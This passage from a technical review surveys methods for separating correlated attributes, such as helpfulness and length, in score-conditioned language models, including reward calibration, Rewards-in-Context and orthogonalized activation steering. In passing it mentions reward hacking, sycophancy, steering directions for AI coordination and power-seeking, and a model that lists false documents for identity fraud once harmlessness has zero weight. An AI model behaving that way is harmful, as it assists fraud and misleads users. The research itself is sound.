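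$$w(a,b)=\frac{p(a)\,p(b)}{p(a,b)}.$$

Helpful short responses get a weight of 0.25/0.16, or about 1.56, and helpful long ones get about 0.74. After weighting, half of the helpful responses are long, the same share as in the whole dataset, so a helpfulness label by itself no longer makes responses longer. If the label also includes length, exact conditioning gives the same result with or without weights, and the weights only make rare combinations count more in training.

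Weighting greatly reduces the effective sample size when a combination is very rare. If helpful short responses and unhelpful long ones each made up 1% of the data, each would need a weight of 25. By a standard formula, the effective sample size would then be only about 8% of the dataset's original size. Weighting also can't supply a combination that never occurs.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*, combined balancing with synthetic examples. They made only 30% of the training texts on each news topic positive, then controlled the topic, sentiment and toxicity of text from GPT-2 medium, a small older model. For each text it drew, the training program also drew one on the same topic with the opposite sentiment.

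They also created *counterfactual* examples, which change one attribute and keep the others. An encoder turned each text into the sum of a topic vector and a sentiment vector. Replacing the sentiment vector with one from a text of the opposite sentiment produced an example of a rare combination of topic and sentiment, so no one had to write it.

Classifiers gave the full method an average score of 92.6% across the three attributes. The score fell to 90.5% without the counterfactual vectors in training, and to 88.5% when the extra sampling was also removed. The best competing method scored 92.2% on balanced data but 86.2% on the skewed data. Much of the advantage came from a further step during generation, which built new vectors for the requested combination, and without that step the score was 86.9%.

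The method needs a lot of training data and an extra classifier to add attribute labels missing from the original data. A 70% to 30% split is also a mild imbalance, and very short, very helpful responses could be much rarer than 30%.

A developer can instead have a language model write the missing responses, for example by shortening helpful responses, and keep the new ones that still score well. But the new responses can differ in style or quality from the originals. In *Controlled Diversity*, Schenke and Baumann (2025) trained models to meet length requirements and found that response quality could change when the training responses came from another source. Training on the model's own responses avoided this.

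Written counterfactuals can also contain the correlation they are meant to remove. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, had language models write 1,000 sets of five responses that ranged from very cold to very warm but kept the same facts and advice. Despite attempts to control length, the warmest response was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of the sets. About 10% of the responses also failed at least one content check.

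### Removing length from the scores

If a reward model favors long responses, a developer can correct its scores before turning them into labels. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat the reward as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the average reward $\hat m(\ell)$ at each length $\ell$ and subtract it:

$$\hat r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\hat m(|y|).$$

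The estimate comes from local regression, which fits a line to responses of similar length and gives the closest ones the most weight.

Suppose 100-word responses have an average reward of 2 and 400-word responses have an average of 5. Subtracting the average for its length gives a 100-word response with a reward of 4 a corrected score of 2, and a 400-word response with a reward of 6 a corrected score of 1. The shorter response now ranks higher and may move into the top bin.

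Across 33 reward models, Huang and colleagues' correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023. A fixed penalty per character lowered it only to 0.209, partly because the penalty made some models favor short responses. Combining the penalty with local regression raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, by an average of 3.11 percentage points. One CPU can correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds.

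They then used the corrected scores to choose better and worse responses for preference training. This raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by about 9.5 points for a Llama 3 model and about 7 for a Gemma 2 model, compared with using the original scores. They didn't train models on score labels, but a developer could apply the same correction before sorting responses into bins.

Developers who train their own reward model can also use training to discourage it from relying on length. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), this worked better than adding a length penalty to an ordinary reward model. A reward model can still be biased toward certain lengths even when its scores have a low overall correlation with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that an earlier method, ODIN, mainly shifted the preference from very long responses to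 medium-length ones.

Huang and colleagues' correction assumes that, on average, longer responses are no better than shorter ones. It also pools responses to different prompts, so it may penalize a detailed explanation because long responses to other prompts got high rewards. *One Bias After Another* warns that corrections based on pooled data may not work for choosing among responses to a single prompt, which is what a score label is used for.

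The paper's alternative compares concise and verbose correct solutions to the same math problems, averaging 171 and 477 words respectively. The difference between the reward model's average internal activity on the two sets gives a direction for verbosity. Removing activity along that direction reduced the older model's preference for verbose solutions and the newer models' preference for concise ones, without lowering accuracy. The developer needs access to the reward model's internals and must construct the pairs. Removing a single direction worked much less well for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for preferences among different models' writing styles.

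### Stating every correlated attribute

Including a correlated attribute in the label can reduce leakage. In the earlier three-attribute example, adding a verbosity label reduced helpfulness's leakage into complexity from 0.40 to 0.11.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that naming one attribute in the training prompts can keep a model from learning it along with another. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on solutions to math problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and removed it after training, the model almost never responded in Spanish but still often used capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned Spanish without the capitals.

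Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish text less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. A verbosity label could work similarly by accounting for a response's length, leaving the helpfulness label to account for other features. But GPT-4.1 had already learned what "Spanish" means. Before training, a model may have learned less about what "complexity:2" means, so numerical labels might not separate attributes as cleanly.

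With this method, GPT-4.1 learned capitalization less reliably when the training prompts mentioned Spanish, though a smaller Qwen model didn't have this problem. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with temporary extra weights. Its basic version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but preserved less of the wanted trait than the instruction did.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) added length limits to training prompts and reported better control of length while response quality stayed high. But an explicit target can distract a model from quality. When Xiao and colleagues gave models running feedback on their length, the models sometimes reached the target on general questions but neglected the content. Fine-tuning gave a better balance between length and content.

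Each additional attribute needs its own scores and spreads the data more thinly. Five attributes with five levels each have 3,125 possible combinations. HelpSteer's 37,120 responses average about 12 per combination, and they are unevenly spread. The user also has to choose a value for every attribute, and some values may be impossible to satisfy together.

### Rewards-in-Context

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to make target scores easier to choose. The user states how much each reward matters, and a formula turns these weights into target scores.

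Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conversations from a dataset with 160,000 prompts, using both good and bad responses. Separate reward models scored each response for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The researchers rescaled each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then wrote the scores after the prompt to one decimal place.

Their formula comes from an idealized problem. Let $w_i$ be the weight on reward $i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and let $z_i$ be its target as a fraction of the reward's range. The problem is to maximize $\sum_i w_i z_i$ while keeping the targets within a limit that represents the trade-off between rewards. For one choice of limit, the solution is

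$$z_i=\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}.$$

For $N$ rewards, the main experiments used a simpler rule, $z_i=\min(1,Nw_i)$. Each reward ran from about −4 to 4, which gives these pairs of targets:

| Weights on two rewards | Proportional to weight | Square-root formula | Rule in main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1.7 and 1.7 | 4 and 4 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.6 and −1.6 | 3.4 and −0.8 | 4 and 0.8 |
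| 1 and 0 | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 |

Setting targets in proportion to the weights works badly because a user who values both rewards equally is given average scores as the targets for both. The other two rules worked better, and about equally well.

Neither rule guarantees that a response can reach both targets. Yang and colleagues chose the trade-off limit in advance instead of estimating it for each prompt, and the rule in the main experiments sets both targets to their maximums when the weights are equal. The most helpful response to a dangerous request may be one of the most harmful, so the data may contain no response that scores close to the maximum on both rewards. A model may then miss one target or both.

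A weight of zero also causes trouble, because the formula turns it into a request for the lowest score. A user who gives harmlessness no weight may only mean that it doesn't matter for their prompts. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks for help getting a bank job with a fake identity, and the model, with no weight on harmlessness, lists the false documents to obtain.

The online stage adds training examples near the best available trade-offs between rewards. For 20,000 prompts, the model generates responses conditioned on the maximum value of every reward except one, and a random value for the remaining one. The new responses are scored, and only those above the 70th percentile on at least one reward are kept. The model is then trained on these responses, labeled with their actual scores, along with some of the original data. Most of the improvement came from training on new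 responses, and the filter added only a little.

Yang and colleagues varied the reward weights and plotted the average rewards on 2,000 test prompts. Rewards-in-Context gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, and of helpfulness and humor rewards, than two reinforcement learning methods. One trained a separate model for each set of weights, and the other averaged the parameters of models trained on single rewards. The helpful–harmless model had two online rounds, and the helpful–humorous model had none.

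| Method | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Separate reinforcement learning for five sets of weights | 1,477 |
| Averaging two reinforcement learning models | 623 |
| Rewards-in-Context, no online rounds | 54 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two online rounds | 153 |

The same reward models labeled the training data and scored the results, so some of the improvement could reflect errors in those reward models. Better trade-offs also don't show that the attributes are independent. The model could have a very good trade-off curve between helpfulness and harmlessness and still change both attributes at every step along it.

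Yang and colleagues also trained on pairs of positively correlated rewards, including verbosity and complexity, whose correlation was 0.35. The model didn't produce a clear trade-off curve. They suggest that it learned the correlation and mostly followed one reward while ignoring the other. Stating both attributes therefore doesn't reliably separate them, even at a moderate correlation. The test was demanding, though, because unequal weights mean asking for a high value of one reward and a low value of the other, against the correlation.

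### Separating directions inside the network

In October 2026, Ogasawara and colleagues proposed a way to steer several correlated traits at once by changing a model's internal activity. They tested the method mostly on Llama 2 7B Chat and did not use score labels.

They found each trait's direction $u$ from the difference in average activity between answers with and without the trait. The usual method adds a multiple of $u$ to the activity. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding $\alpha$ times the first and $\beta$ times the second moves the activity along the first by

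$$\alpha+\beta c.$$

The directions for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems and desire for power had a similarity of 0.87. Adding one unit of each moves the activity 1.87 units along the first direction, which over-steers it. Adding one and subtracting the other moves it only 0.13 units along that direction, because the two changes nearly cancel.

A program can instead set the activity's position along each direction to a chosen value. But setting the second trait then shifts the first, so the result depends on the order. Orthogonalization avoids this by solving for both traits together. If the columns of $U$ are the directions and $x$ is the current activity, the traits' coordinates are

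$$z=(U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top x.$$

Each trait has its own coordinate in $z$. The program replaces $z$ with the requested coordinates $z^*$ and changes the activity from $x$ to $x+U(z^*-z)$. Activity unrelated to the chosen directions stays the same.

To measure leakage, Ogasawara and colleagues held one trait's setting fixed and varied the other's. They scored the first trait by how strongly the model favored the multiple-choice answer that shows it. *Sensitivity* is the standard deviation of this score as the other setting changes, averaged over settings of the first trait, so a lower value means less leakage. The table gives the averages for five highly correlated pairs, with each trait in a pair measured in turn.

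| Method | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Adding directions | 1.508 |
| Setting positions, measured trait first | 0.975 |
| Setting positions, measured trait second | 0.355 |
| Setting orthogonalized coordinates | 0.827 |

Orthogonalization reduced sensitivity by 45% compared with adding directions. Setting positions one after the other gives a lower average sensitivity over the two orders (0.665), but it protects the second trait and harms the first.

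Ogasawara and colleagues also measured how far each method could move each trait, because low sensitivity could just mean that a method barely steers the model. With the other trait set low or high, the average ranges were 1.55 and 1.79, respectively, for adding directions, and 3.22 and 3.51 for orthogonalization. Orthogonalization's advantage was smaller when GPT-5-mini rated free-form responses from 0 to 10, with ranges of 1.9 and 2.8 for adding directions and 2.2 and 3.3 for orthogonalization. Setting positions in sequence barely changed these ratings.

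On Qwen3 8B, a newer model, orthogonalization gave a wider range than adding directions when the second trait was low (0.69 against 0.54) but a narrower one when that trait was high (0.38 against 0.62). The method also requires access to the network's internal activity and examples for each trait, but it adds little computation.

Some leakage remains because the new coordinates don't make the original directions perpendicular. Changing the second coordinate still moves the activity along $u_2$, which overlaps with $u_1$. Even perpendicular directions may not prevent leakage because, as *Steering Without Breaking* points out, later parts of the network can mix attributes again.

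Warmth and sycophancy remained partly entangled even with the orthogonalized method. Without steering, Llama 2 favored the warm answer on 61.5% of test questions. Reducing sycophancy lowered this to 26.5%. Adding the warmth direction raised it only to 30.0%, while the orthogonalized method raised it to 43.0% at the same level of sycophancy. Ogasawara and colleagues think the two traits are partly linked in the model, and that some of their training examples showed both.

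### Dependence that the task requires

One objection to all these remedies is that some of the dependence between attributes is real. For example, a complete answer may need more words. If a developer makes helpfulness independent of length on every prompt, the model may omit necessary information or pad simple answers.

The goal can be narrower, however. *One Bias After Another* requires only that length not affect the reward when correctness stays the same. A similar rule for a conditioned model would be that requesting more helpfulness changes length only as much as the task requires.

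Suppose a model writes 120 words when asked for helpfulness 2 and 300 when asked for helpfulness 4. If the shortest response to the same prompt that careful raters score 4 is 200 words long, then 80 of the 180 extra words were needed and 100 were avoidable. This is only an estimate, because someone could still write a shorter response that deserves a 4.

How much a developer should remove from the scores depends on the goal. In HelpSteer, subtracting everything that a straight-line fit on verbosity predicts would remove about 7% of the variation in helpfulness. If the goal is only to remove the effect of verbosity among equally correct responses, the helpfulness scores would stay almost unchanged, because verbosity adds little to the prediction once correctness is known. But if annotators also overrated the correctness of longer responses, holding the correctness ratings fixed would hide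 part of the bias.
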